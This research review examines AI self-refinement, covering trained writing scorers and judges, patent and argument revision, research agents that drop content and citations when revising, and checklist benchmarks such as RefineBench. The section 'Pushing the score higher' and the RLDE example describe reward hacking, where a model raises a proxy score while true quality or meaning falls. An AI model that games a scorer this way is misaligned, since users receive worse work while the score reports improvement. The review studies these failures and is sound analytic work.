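Each edited paragraph can be paired with its original, and the edited version is presumably better. The writer who did the editing also scored both versions from 1 to 10. One writer's median score for the drafts was 7 and another's was 2, so the researchers rescaled each person's scores. The score for a paragraph about waiting in a car during a storm rose from 3.3 to 7.0 after editing.

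For the 2025 paper, Chakrabarty and colleagues used 1,000 of their 1,282 pairs for training. Each pair provided four training examples. In two, the scorer was given both versions, once in each order, and had to pick the edited one. In the other two, it was given a single version and had to predict its score. The most accurate scorer was ModernBERT-Large, a fairly small model that processes text but does not generate it.

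The writers who scored the edited versions had just done the editing, so they had a reason to see an improvement. But when 12 of the original 18 writers ranked three versions of paragraphs they had not edited, they still put the writer-edited version first 65% of the time.

### General-purpose judges preferred the machine's prose

To test the scorer, the researchers combined five sets of comparisons into a benchmark of 4,729 judgments. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge or scorer chose the text labelled as better. Guessing would give 50%.

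| Judge or scorer | Author or machine imitation | *New Yorker* and machine stories | Edited machine prose | Author or student imitation | Chatbot users' votes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 56.2 | 37.8 | 47.7 | 55.4 | 40.9 |
| o1 | 25.8 | 67.4 | 39.8 | 68.7 | 56.7 | 51.7 |
| o3 | 67.7 | 85.4 | 41.4 | 67.5 | 59.6 | 64.3 |
| Pangram (AI detector) | 100.0 | 72.6 | 56.5 | 47.3 | 48.4 | 65.0 |
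| Trained scorer | 99.8 | 80.6 | 72.6 | 67.3 | 51.0 | 74.3 |

In the first set, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had each imitated 280 paragraphs by authors including the Nobel laureates Alice Munro and Annie Ernaux. GPT-4o chose the machine's version over the author's 92.5% of the time. Self-preference alone can't explain this, because half of the machine versions were Claude's. Even if GPT-4o had chosen its own text every time, it must have chosen Claude's over the author's in at least 85% of the comparisons with Claude's text.

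In one published example, Ernaux recalls a restaurant that treated its less fashionable customers with contempt. In the model's version, the narrator calls the meal "the precise moment when social class became visible to me". The judge preferred this version and praised its emotional depth. The professional editors would probably have cut the line as needless exposition.

The first and fourth sets are somewhat weaker evidence, because nobody compared the texts in them. The researchers assumed that the established author's paragraph was better. Pangram, which only estimates whether a machine wrote a text, scored 100% on the first set, so the trained scorer could have reached 99.8% by recognising machine prose. On the three sets where people chose between the texts, the trained scorer averaged 68%, o3 62% and GPT-4o 50%.

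The results on edited machine prose matter most for self-refinement. Professional writers ranked a draft, a model's edit of it and a writer's edit of it, and all three general-purpose judges in the table disagreed with the writers about 60% of the time. A loop that followed these judges would often have rejected the edits that writers liked. All three judges are now old, but o3 did hardly better here than GPT-4o, despite its large gains elsewhere. The trained scorer agreed with the writers on 72.6% of pairs, but it had learned from the same kind of paragraph.

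### Twenty rewrites and nine writers

The revision procedure begins with a draft by GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B. A version of the same model, fine-tuned on the writers' edits, lists the weak passages and the fault in each. It then writes a replacement for each passage and inserts it into the paragraph. The model repeats this process 20 times from the same draft, and the scorer rates every result.

The 2024 study suggests why producing many rewrites might help. The rewritten paragraphs ranked no higher when writers, rather than the model, marked the weak passages, so finding faults was not the main difficulty. The model simplified ornate sentences well, turning "confusion clouded his understanding like the haze hanging over the park" into "he remained confused". But when a passage lacked detail, it tended to add ornament, such as a pie crust that "cradles a sea of silky custard". With 20 attempts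 to choose from, the scorer can filter out the worst of these.

For the test with readers, the researchers used 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. They discarded any rewrite that scored below its draft, then kept the highest-scoring one and another chosen at random. Nine professional writers ranked the draft and the two rewrites by overall quality. Three of them judged each set, giving 300 rankings.

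The selected rewrite had an average rank of 1.58, the random one 2.09 and the draft 2.26. These ranks should add up to 6 but total 5.93, perhaps because of how the researchers combined the rankings. A rank of 1.58 means the selected rewrite won about 71% of its comparisons. It had the best average rank in all three kinds of writing and for both models, most clearly in fiction and for GPT-4o.

The paper's headline figure of 66% is how often the experts agreed with the scorer about which of two texts was better. Agreement rose with the difference in score:

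| Difference between the two scores | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points or less | 55% |
| More than 1 point | 72.2% |
| More than 3 points | 80% |

These figures look modest, but writers don't always agree with each other either. In the 2024 rankings, the coefficient of agreement among three writers was 0.505, where 1 is perfect agreement. If that is an average over the sets of three paragraphs, two writers ordered a pair of paragraphs the same way only about 60% of the time.

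In one published set, a novelist remembers their father's faith in their work. The scorer gave the draft 3.30, the random rewrite 4.43 and the selected rewrite 6.84, and the experts ranked them in the same order. The draft ends with the father's belief as a compass for the narrator's life, while the selected version ends "I swear I can still hear him now". The selected version is also about a third shorter, so at least in this case its higher score did not come from added length.

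### How much was due to selection?

The average rank improved by 0.17 from the draft to the random rewrite and by another 0.51 from the random rewrite to the selected one, so three quarters of the gain on this measure came from selection. The scorer also influenced the random rewrite, which was chosen from rewrites that scored at least as well as the draft.

If each of the 100 sets counts once, the standard error of a difference in average rank is at most about 0.14. The selected rewrite was therefore clearly better than the random one, but the random one may have been no better than the draft. If the selected rewrite beat the draft at least as often as it beat the random rewrite, then, given the ranks, the random rewrite beat the draft in at most about 60% of cases.

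The 2024 study gives stronger evidence for rewriting without selection. The model rewrote each draft once, with professional edits as examples in its prompt and no scorer. On average, the writers ranked a writer-edited version 1.47, the model's rewrite 1.99 and the draft 2.55, where 1 is best. By the same reasoning, the rewrite beat the draft between 54% and 78% of the time. The draft came from a careful prompt, so this is a fairer test than the 2023 dialogue experiment. However, the model saw the professional edits only when rewriting, and they might have improved a first draft too.

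Both steps therefore seem to help, and selection helped more in the 2025 test. The test did not compare the selected rewrite with the scorer's pick from 20 first drafts. If readers liked that draft as much, the editing steps would be unnecessary.

### Pushing the score higher

The scorer chose once among 20 rewrites, and the procedure did not revise the winner. More rounds or more candidates would raise the score further but could eventually become reward hacking. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), this begins when the true quality of the chosen texts starts to fall while their score keeps rising. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) states that quality commonly rises at first and then falls as a scorer picks from more texts, and that combining several scorers reduces the problem without removing it.

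The nine writers saw only two points on this curve, a single rewrite and the best of 20. Quality was higher for the best of 20, but it could have peaked at five candidates or kept rising up to 100.

Repeated rounds would probably be riskier. Later rewrites tend to raise the score only slightly, and for differences of half a point or less the scorer was right only 55% of the time. Many small gains could add up to a large one, but the 80% agreement on large differences was measured on texts after a single round. It may not hold for texts revised repeatedly to raise their score.

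The scorer was trained only on machine drafts and their edited versions, and could not properly reward human prose that was better than these. For a later analysis, Chakrabarty and colleagues added 100 paragraphs by prize-winning authors, all marked 10, and 80 by creative-writing students, all marked 7.5. These marks reflect who wrote the paragraphs, since nobody had scored them individually.

*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) used the scorer only on passages of 150 to 400 words, the lengths it was trained on. The scores rose slightly with how unpredictable the text was (a correlation of about 0.1 for machine prose). A long refinement loop could therefore raise the scores by making sentences odd, although in about a third of the tests on human prose the scores fell again when the text became too unpredictable. General-purpose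 judges may instead favor predictable text, if the familiarity explanation of self-preference is right.

No study from 2026 appears to have run this scorer over many rounds and had readers judge the results. Recent work has mostly used expert standards to train the writing model. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this with rubrics aligned with human experts. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) also trains with rubrics rather than professional edits. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's output to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time. This is encouraging because training can optimize for a score much more strongly than choosing among 20 texts can, but the model was small and had plenty of room to improve.

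### Professional and ordinary readers

The writers who supplied the edits and those who checked the results had similar training, mostly in American graduate writing programmes. Ordinary readers often have different preferences. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 such writers and three models imitated 50 well-known authors. A majority of expert judges preferred the human version in 82.7% of 150 pairs, while a majority of lay judges did so in 44.0%.

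Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, report what seems to be the same experiment with 516 general readers. Their odds ratios imply that an individual expert chose the machine's text about 27% of the time and a general reader about 57%. Experts disliked texts that an AI detector could easily identify as machine-written, but general readers were much less sensitive to this.

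Lay judges praised writing that flowed and was easy to follow. One complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for them. Experts wrote more about narrative voice, imagery and what the characters were thinking. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) found a similar split among 101 readers in five earlier studies. One group, mostly non-experts, gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary, while the other, mostly experts, gave more to themes, rhetorical variety and changes of emotion.

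The trained scorer shows the same division. It predicted the chatbot users' votes correctly 51.0% of the time, no better than guessing. Some of those texts were much longer than its training paragraphs, but it did well on the even longer *New Yorker* set, so length is unlikely to be the whole reason. Ordinary readers also agree little with each other (a kappa of about 0.1 in the imitation experiment), which makes their choices hard to predict. Still, o3 predicted 59.6% of the same votes correctly, so they contain a pattern that the scorer had not learned.

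Experts and lay readers can also agree. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on an author's complete works, experts preferred its imitations to the human ones in 62% of pairs, and lay judges did in 69%. A revision might please both groups too, but only professionals ranked the selected rewrites. Lay readers who never minded a cliché may gain little from its removal, and they may find a subtler ending harder to follow.

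## Patents, arguments and reports: what repeated revision changes

Working documents are harder to judge from the page than stories because they also have a practical purpose. A patent application has to protect an invention, and a report has to contain the facts somebody asked for. A revision can read better than the draft but serve its purpose less well, and an overall score may not show this. Several studies from 2026 tracked such documents through revision and found both gains and losses.

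### Patent drafts and an attorney's scores

A patent application describes an invention and includes claims, numbered sentences that define what the patent would legally protect. In *Vibe Patenting*, Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026) had language models turn scientific reports into complete applications with figures. A judge scored each draft from 1 to 10 on five qualities: resistance to an examiner's objections, strength of the claims, technical disclosure, figures and readiness for filing. The researchers ran the judge five times on each draft and averaged the scores.

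They compared two kinds of revision. In guided revision, the writing model received its draft with the judge's scores, criticisms and suggestions. In generic revision, it received the draft and a request to improve it. The table shows the judge's average scores for nine inventions.

| Writing model's setting | First draft | Generic revision, round 4 | Guided revision, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5.43 | 6.33 | 6.71 |
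| Long reasoning | 6.26 | 6.73 | 7.18 |

Generic revision achieved 70% of the guided gain at the fast setting and about half at the other, but its scores tended to level off while the guided scores kept rising. The judge was part of the guided revision process but not the generic one, so the extra 0.4 points or so from guidance are weaker evidence than the rest of the gain.

A patent attorney scored some of the drafts on the same five qualities, giving 22 pairs of scores. Koike-Akino and colleagues don't report the attorney's scores by round, so the comparison tests the judge's reliability but doesn't show whether the attorney's scores rose with revision.

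| Quality | Correlation between judge and attorney | Judge's score minus attorney's |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | 0.83 | +2.61 |
| Technical disclosure | 0.62 | +3.41 |
| Readiness for filing | 0.21 | +1.57 |
| Claims | 0.10 | +0.06 |
| Resistance to objections | 0.04 | +1.58 |
| Overall | 0.72 | +1.85 |

The overall correlation of 0.72 between the judge and the attorney seems to depend mostly on the figures and the disclosure. For the claims, they gave nearly the same average score but disagreed about which drafts had the stronger claims. With 22 pairs, a correlation has to exceed about 0.42 to be significant, so some weak agreement may have gone undetected. A second attorney might also have disagreed with the first.

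If the overall gap stayed at 1.85 points, the measured gain would be accurate, but the attorney would score the best revised drafts at only about 5.3. On the judge's scale, a 5 means several material weaknesses or one major one. The low correlations are a bigger problem, because they make a higher score for claims weak evidence that the claims improved.

### Eleven rounds of edits to an argument

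People did compare an early version with a late one for arguments. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) trained a small Llama model to edit hostile, flippant or confusing arguments from online discussions. The training rewarded edits that resembled a human editor's and that led a classifier to rate the argument as appropriate. A human-like edit had to keep the sentence fluent and close to its original meaning, and follow a pattern of additions and deletions common among human editors.

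The researchers then had the model edit its own output until the share of appropriate arguments stopped rising, which took 11 rounds. The model gave a reason for each edit but wrote no separate critique. The results cover 225 arguments.

| Measure | Round 1 | Round 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments the classifier rated appropriate | 42.2% | 66.2% |
| Edits that kept the sentence fluent | 75.7% | 45.3% |
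| Edits that stayed close in meaning | 91.5% | 84.7% |
| Edits that followed a common human pattern | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| Edits that passed all three checks | 66.9% | 37.5% |
| Similarity of the whole argument to the original (1 = identical) | 0.74 | 0.50 |

The drop of about 0.30 in fluency was measured on the suggested edits, not the finished text. By the last round, the model was suggesting about half as many edits, perhaps because it had already fixed the easy faults, and more of them failed the check. In one published example, it replaced "don't understand anything" with "may not understand the value of", which made the sentence ungrammatical.

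Ziegenbein and colleagues also write that the arguments as a whole became less fluent, but by their own measure fluency improved: perplexity fell from 38.5 to 26.6, and they count lower values as better. The text became more predictable, which fits their conclusion that repeated editing moves arguments towards a generic kind of appropriateness.

Three native English speakers compared four edited versions of 100 arguments for overall quality. The round 11 version came first 82% of the time and the round 1 version 9% of the time. Ignoring ties, round 11 therefore beat round 1 in 82% to 91% of cases. This is the strongest human preference for a late round over the first in any experiment discussed so far. The human judgments matter more here because the classifier that measured appropriateness had also guided the training.

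Readers' preference for the last version doesn't show that it kept the author's point, since they may reasonably prefer a calm argument to an angry one whatever the author meant. But some change was necessary, because removing an insult makes a text less similar to the original.

### Small changes that add up

The edits could pass the meaning check one by one while the argument drifted, because the check compared each edit with the sentence as it stood in that round. Let y₀ be the author's text, yₜ the version after round t, and d a distance in meaning. Then

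d(y₀, y₁₁) ≤ d(y₀, y₁) + d(y₁, y₂) + … + d(y₁₀, y₁₁).

The check keeps each term on the right small, but eleven small changes in the same direction can still add up to a large one. Comparing every version with y₀ would show the drift.

The training experiments show a similar trade-off. When the researchers rewarded appropriateness alone, the classifier rated 90% of the edited arguments appropriate after one round, compared with 40% for the untrained model, but similarity to the original fell from 0.71 to 0.33. When they added a reward for staying close in meaning, 95% of edits did so, but the share of fluent edits fell from 66% to 37%. With a reward for fluency instead, 87% of edits were fluent, but the share that stayed close in meaning fell from 82% to 61%.

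A model can often raise one score by sacrificing something the score doesn't measure. *RLDE* (2026), on document editing, describes an extreme case. Readability formulas favour short words and sentences, so a model whose only goal is a better readability score may delete words and clauses until the document loses its meaning. In a single round, the model trained with Ziegenbein and colleagues' combined reward avoided the worst of this and did better than the untrained model on all three checks.

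### The writer's voice and conclusion

Even one revision can change a text's meaning. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays on self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. An expert commented on each essay, and the student then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three commercial models.

One student argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. This reverses the student's reason but keeps the conclusion, so the argument no longer makes sense. A reader who hadn't seen the draft might blame the student for the mistake.

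The models also made the essays less personal. They cut pronoun use by 40% to 60% when asked for a general revision, and by 31% to 56% even when told to make minimal edits. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any word class by less than 5%. In one essay, a model replaced a student's aside about *Back to the Future* with a phrase about "futuristic fiction".

In a separate experiment, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use a chatbot. Those who had it write much of the text found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice than people without a chatbot found theirs. Both groups were about equally satisfied with their essays, so a satisfaction score alone would not have shown this loss. But the people who relied on the chatbot chose how much to use it, so they may have differed from the others to begin with.

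### What reports lose in revision

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured lost content in reports by five deep research agents, systems that search the web and write long documents with citations. Each question had its own checklist, averaging 13 to 26 requirements depending on the dataset. A judge marked each requirement as absent, partly covered or fully covered.

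A language model playing the user then asked the agent to add or correct one item, or to change the format. Because this feedback came from outside the agent, these tests don't measure self-refinement. A third condition, in which the agent was told only to reflect on its report and revise it, is much closer to self-refinement.

The break rate is the share of requirements met before a revision that the revision then loses or weakens:

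break rate = requirements whose score fell / requirements at least partly covered before

If a report covers 12 requirements and the revision drops one and weakens two others, the break rate is 3/12, or 25%.

| Instruction | Lowest and highest break rate | Average of the five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Add or correct one item | 23.5%–38.6% | 31.5% |
| Change the format | 14.0%–27.8% | 20.7% |
| Reflect and revise | 8.5%–20.5% | 13.0% |

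In nearly every case, the agents did what the user asked more than 90% of the time. But an agent that adds one item and weakens almost a third of the others can easily make the report less complete. After a request about content, coverage of the checklist fell for four of the five agents. After reflection, it rose by about 3.6 percentage points for one agent, hardly changed for two and fell for two.

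Some of the apparent losses of content could also have been errors by the judge. Two of the researchers therefore checked the judge's before-and-after verdicts on 30 requirements marked as broken, and agreed with about 96% of those verdicts. Most of the losses were probably real, although independent checkers would have been more convincing.

In one example, the user asked only for more varied sentences in an article about the software company Palantir. The rewritten passage was livelier and called the company's software "a digital Sherlock Holmes", but it no longer mentioned Foundry, the company's product for businesses, and a later paragraph was missing.

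When Perplexity's agent was told to reflect, its presentation scores rose by 2.5 to 6 points, but 68% of the revised reports had no citations. A judge that scored only presentation would have recorded an improvement and missed the loss of citations.

Over several rounds, some agents produced gradually more complete reports, but they also undid earlier corrections. For Perplexity's agent, the share of requested changes still in place fell from 90% in the second version to 66% in the fourth.

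How an agent revises may explain part of the loss. According to *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026), LangChain's agent researches and writes the whole report again for each revision. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it had the highest break rate after requests about content but the lowest after reflection, so starting again can't be the whole explanation.

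For OpenAI's agent, turning the user's request into a step-by-step edit plan lowered the break rate from 29.6% to 16.1%. Giving the revision to a separate model lowered it to 10.7%, and coverage rose by 5.1 points instead of falling by 3.7. Much of the lost content was therefore avoidable, but the citations still became less accurate.

### Damage over longer sequences

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) ran a longer test in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, using edits that can be undone. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into categories and then merge it back. A perfect editor would return the original, so any difference in content is damage.

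After 20 edits, the three best of 19 models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, had lost or corrupted about a quarter of the content on average. These were difficult edits that a user had requested, so a loop that only polishes prose might do less harm. Results from short tests predicted results from long ones poorly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both preserved about 91% of the content after two edits, but after 20, GPT 5 preserved 48% and Kimi K2.5 preserved 64%.

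A general-purpose judge may miss this kind of damage. Laban and colleagues compared their specialised measures, which check details such as the quantities in a recipe, with general measures of similarity, including GPT 5.4 as a judge. The general measures explained at most 25% of the variation in the specialised scores.

A similar difference appears in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), where a model rephrased medical notes five times. The rephrased notes remained about as useful for predicting whether a patient would return to hospital, but became less useful for assigning diagnosis codes, which depend on finer details.

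### A consistent judge and inconsistent readers

Running a judge several times reduces random error, but doesn't show that readers would agree with it. In *AEGIX PULSE*, Zhao, Chen and Chen (2026) tested a commercial system that writes social media posts. They had DeepSeek-V3 write posts with increasing amounts of background information, then revise 48 of them at a user's request. One revision used only the post and the request, while the other also used the original task and brand information. They compared the two revisions with each other, but not with the original draft.

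A Qwen model scored every text three times on a five-point scale. Depending on the quality being scored, 97% to 99% of its repeated scores differed by no more than one point. People reviewed a subset of 24 tasks.

| Information added | Change in judge's score | Change in human score |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the task | +0.06 | −0.03 |
| Brand profile | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Style of earlier successful posts | −0.06 | +0.24 |
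| Original context during revision | +0.29 | +0.19 |

The judge and the people agreed on the direction of the effect only for revision, and the judge's result there was not statistically significant after correcting for the four hypotheses tested.

The human scores don't prove the judge wrong either. The first two reviewers agreed no better than chance (a kappa of 0), and a third settled their many disagreements. With so few tasks, noise alone could have reversed the direction of some of these small effects. Zhao and colleagues work for the company that makes the system, but they committed to their analysis in advance and reported the unfavourable results.

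Their scoring rule for revisions could be useful elsewhere. The judge gave five separate scores, including one for making the requested change and one for preserving everything else, and the lowest became the overall score. A revision that gets 5 for four qualities and 1 for preserving content therefore scores 1 overall, although its average is 4.2.

This works only if the judge detects the loss. It gave both kinds of revision a perfect average of 5 for preserving facts, while the human review found a factual error or a broken constraint in 26% of the texts checked. The two figures are not directly comparable, because most of those texts were first drafts and a revision can preserve a mistake.

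## Revision scored against a fixed checklist

Most of the benefit of revising without feedback disappears when revisions are scored against a fixed checklist. The requirements are set before the model writes anything, so a revision can score higher only by meeting more of them. Readers and judges who compare two versions, by contrast, can decide what matters after seeing them.

### A thousand problems with their own checklists

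*RefineBench* applies such checklists to 1,000 problems in 11 domains. The problems include California bar exam questions, essay questions from three South Korean universities, and mathematics and science problems from existing collections. Each problem has its own checklist, with an average of 9.9 yes-or-no items. A few institutions supplied their own lists, but for most problems, language models drafted the items from a reference answer and the researchers corrected them. Experts with doctorates approved 96.1% of the 854 items for 100 sampled problems.

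Each of 34 models wrote an answer and could then revise it up to four times. The instructions were to keep refining, or to stop if the model thought there was absolutely nothing left to refine. They didn't include writing a critique, so the test omits the feedback step of methods such as SELF-REFINE, although many of the models could reason privately before rewriting. GPT-4.1 marked every version against the checklist, and the models did not see its marks.

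An answer passes on the main score only if it meets every item, so one mistake by the evaluator, GPT-4.1, can change the result. GPT-4.1 agreed with human experts on 90 of 100 sampled items. If it wrongly rejected 10% of the items an answer had met, and did so independently, a perfect answer to a ten-item problem would fail 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). It accepted 98.9% of the items when it marked the reference answers, so it probably rejects fewer than 10% of the items that good answers meet.

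### Small gains without feedback

The table shows results for five of the models. In the last column, the model learned after each version which items it had failed.

| Model | Answers meeting every item, first → fifth version | Average share of items met, first → fifth version | Answers meeting every item, fifth version with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% → 31.3% | 72.5% → 71.4% | 94.7% |
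| GPT-5 | 27.5% → 29.1% | 53.4% → 58.6% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% → 21.8% | 67.9% → 64.2% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% → 20.8% | 64.5% → 64.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% → 7.9% | 44.8% → 34.5% | 91.4% |

Without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points, or 18 additional complete answers out of 1,000, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 points before rounding. The largest gain for any model was 2.6 points, and 20 of the 34 models ended with lower scores than their first drafts received.

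The average share of checklist items met fell for 21 models, including all 13 that were not trained to reason at length. Gemini's share fell even though more of its answers were complete, so its revisions must have completed some answers and dropped required points from others. DeepSeek-R1's share fell much more. Between its second and third versions, 19.1% of the items went from met to unmet and only 8.1% went the other way. It also used 69.7% fewer reasoning tokens to revise its first version than to write it.

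These changes are much smaller than the gains reported for dialogue in 2023, but the two experiments measured different things. A reply can win a comparison by being more engaging without meeting more of the checklist's requirements.

### What the feedback gave away

With feedback, Claude Opus 4.1's score rose from 18.7% to 98.4%. Most of the other large models also improved greatly. The researchers conclude that models can carry out a correction but struggle to identify what needs correcting. In the translation experiment, GPT-4 likewise fixed its errors once a program with a reference translation had located them.

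Two further conditions help explain the difference. In one, the model received feedback on only half of the checklist. It handled those items well but made little progress on the others, so pointing out some faults did little to help it find the rest.

In the other condition, the model saw the whole checklist but not which items its draft had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reached 75.8%, and Llama 3.1 70B rose from 4.7% to 48.2%. For both models, this was roughly 70% of the gain they made when told exactly which items they had failed. They could often find the faults in their own drafts once they had the checklist, so what they had mainly lacked was the criteria.

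Some of the feedback also contained the solution. In one biology problem, the model must pick the three correct entries from a list of eight pairs of species, each with a type of mimicry or other signal. One item on the checklist is whether the response lists only the right entries, "i.e., 1, 4, and 8". The feedback condition turns failed items into instructions, so a model that failed this one would only have to copy the numbers. The same items then determine its new score. The 98.4% is therefore good evidence that a model can follow precise instructions, but it overstates how well the model would respond to a teacher's hints.

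As with the 2023 dialogue drafts, a fair test of revision would give the model the same information for its first attempt as for later ones, here the checklist, but *RefineBench* has no such condition.

Differences between models are hard to interpret too, because each model revised its own draft and received feedback on its own failures. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) notes that earlier studies don't show whether the differences would remain if every model started from the same draft with the same complete feedback. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which models sometimes kept wrong answers even when the critiques were written with access to the correct answers.

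A model can also write a checklist itself. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes TICK, in which a model breaks the request into yes-or-no questions and uses its own answers to revise. Human raters agreed with each other substantially more often when given the same checklists. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a separate small model writes the criteria, and six writing models revise up to four times using the resulting feedback. Their scores rose, but the loop accepts a draft only when its score is high enough, so some of the rise may come from aiming at the criteria.

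### Law, essays and style

Nearly half of the problems are in mathematics and statistics, where revision often can't fix a wrong approach. Law (142 problems) and the humanities and social sciences (185) are closer to the other writing tasks covered here. The paper gives no overall result for free-form answers, which would include mathematical proofs anyway.

The largest gains were in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 improved by 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 5.0, while changes in science and mathematics ranged from −1.2 to +2.5. Those legal gains are only about 11 and 7 additional complete answers, respectively, and GPT-5 revised poorly in law. The researchers do not discuss the humanities separately.

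The form of bar exam questions may make revision more useful. In one, Steve agrees to sell Belle a lakeside plot with five century-old oaks, then decides to sell it to a higher bidder and cut down the trees. The 15 checklist items include whether Belle can get a court order to protect the trees and whether she could pay less if Steve felled them first. A model that rereads its answer may add a paragraph on another remedy. None of the items penalises length, so the extra paragraph can only help its score.

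Readers may care about things that these checklists ignore. The models that drafted them were instructed to ask about specific content rather than clarity, fluency or logical soundness. The marking note for one Korean sociology question includes the ability to develop a valid personal perspective, but none of the question's ten checklist items covers this. A revision that made the essay better organised or more original could therefore leave its score unchanged. The professional translators who preferred DeepSeek-V3's revisions for their fluency were responding to this kind of improvement.

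So the small gains on *RefineBench* show that a model told only to improve its answer rarely adds the missing content, but readers in other experiments may still have been right to prefer revisions. All 34 models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published *RefineBench* results for the strongest models of late 2026.

### A bare instruction to revise

Part of the gain after feedback may come from the second attempt alone, as in Alexander's data-analysis projects. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured this by giving some models feedback and telling others only to revise. The main test used requests with requirements that a program can check, such as length or the use of certain keywords. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B wrote 1,080 responses, which had to meet 1,664 requirements in total, and revised each response once.

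Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied the feedback, so only the condition without feedback resembles self-refinement. The judge saw both the request and the response in one condition, but only the response in another, where it had to infer the task. A program scored the results rather than a second judge.

The researchers repeated the experiment with factual questions and school arithmetic. For the factual questions, the judge in the restricted condition saw the question but not the source that contained the answer.

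| Feedback before the rewrite | Requirements met | Factual questions correct | Arithmetic problems correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, no rewrite | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| None, told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Judge with the request or source | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Judge without it | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Program that knew what had failed | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On the main test, the bare instruction fixed 98 unmet requirements and broke 56 met ones, for a gain of 2.5 points. Feedback from the judge that saw the request led to a gain of 3.8 points, so about two thirds of its apparent benefit was available without any feedback. On a smaller set of 300 responses, the bare instruction gained slightly more in the first round (5.9 points against 4.8), and Kumar and colleagues do not claim that the judge's feedback was better. After three rounds on that set, however, the share of requirements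 met had risen from 85.1% to about 92.6% with feedback, compared with 89.9% with the bare instruction.

Rewriting with bad feedback gave worse results than rewriting with none. When the judge hadn't seen the request, the rewrites fixed 90 requirements but broke 331. When the judge saw the topic of the request but not its rules on format and length, the rewrites still lost 8 points. These results matter for systems in which a critic sees less than the writer does. Rewrites gained 3.6 points when the feedback was only a score from 1 to 5, compared with 5.9 points when there was no report at all.

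The bare instruction had the opposite effect on arithmetic, turning 69 of 265 correct solutions into incorrect ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can reread a request and find a rule it broke, but has nothing new to consult after solving an arithmetic problem. An instruction to revise may then lead it to change a correct answer. The models in *RefineBench* could decline to revise, which may be one reason their scores fell less. *RefineBench* also hid its checklist items, whereas here the model could find every requirement by rereading the request.

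Essays and stories fall somewhere in between. A writer can reread the request and notice a missing character, but can't tell from the request whether the ending is moving. The control therefore needs repeating with open-ended writing and human readers before anyone applies the two-thirds figure to essays and stories.

### People given the same second chance

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, gave people and models the same chance to reconsider their answers. In one task, the people and models read 908 film reviews and guessed each one's rating from 1 to 10. They then saw their first guess and could keep or change it, with no new information.

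People's average squared error fell from 2.43 to 2.00, an improvement of 17.8%. All five models got worse, by 5% to 29%. The models had started with lower errors, between 1.59 and 2.01, so the average person had more room to improve and only reached roughly the same level. But the three best people also improved, from 1.60 to 1.21. On multiple-choice mathematics, people improved by 6.0%, while the models' changes ranged from −1.8% to +0.6%. The main experiment used models from 2024 and early 2025, and tests of GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern.

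This study tested rating rather than writing, but a model that scores its own drafts has to make similar judgments. On this evidence, asking it to reconsider a score may make the score less accurate.

Tao and colleagues explain the failure with information theory. They argue that revision can't reduce the model's uncertainty, because the model wrote the first answer itself and rereading it adds no outside information about the right answer. This can't be a general law, because the people in the experiment had no outside information either and still improved. Further thought can reveal something that was already in the material. In *RefineBench*, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when it reasoned for longer, although this raised the scores of all its versions and did not make the later ones improve faster.

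### Do better judges produce better revisions?

If feedback adds something beyond a second attempt, its quality should matter. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared two judges on 200 medical and 200 scientific questions. Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B, both much smaller than current leading models, wrote the answers.

The judge read the answer and a rubric for the question, then chose up to three general pieces of advice from a list of eight, such as checking facts or covering every part of the question. It turned this advice into specific comments in a separate step, without the rubric, which made the comments less likely to reveal the rubric than the feedback in *RefineBench*. The writer revised once, and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored both versions against the rubric.

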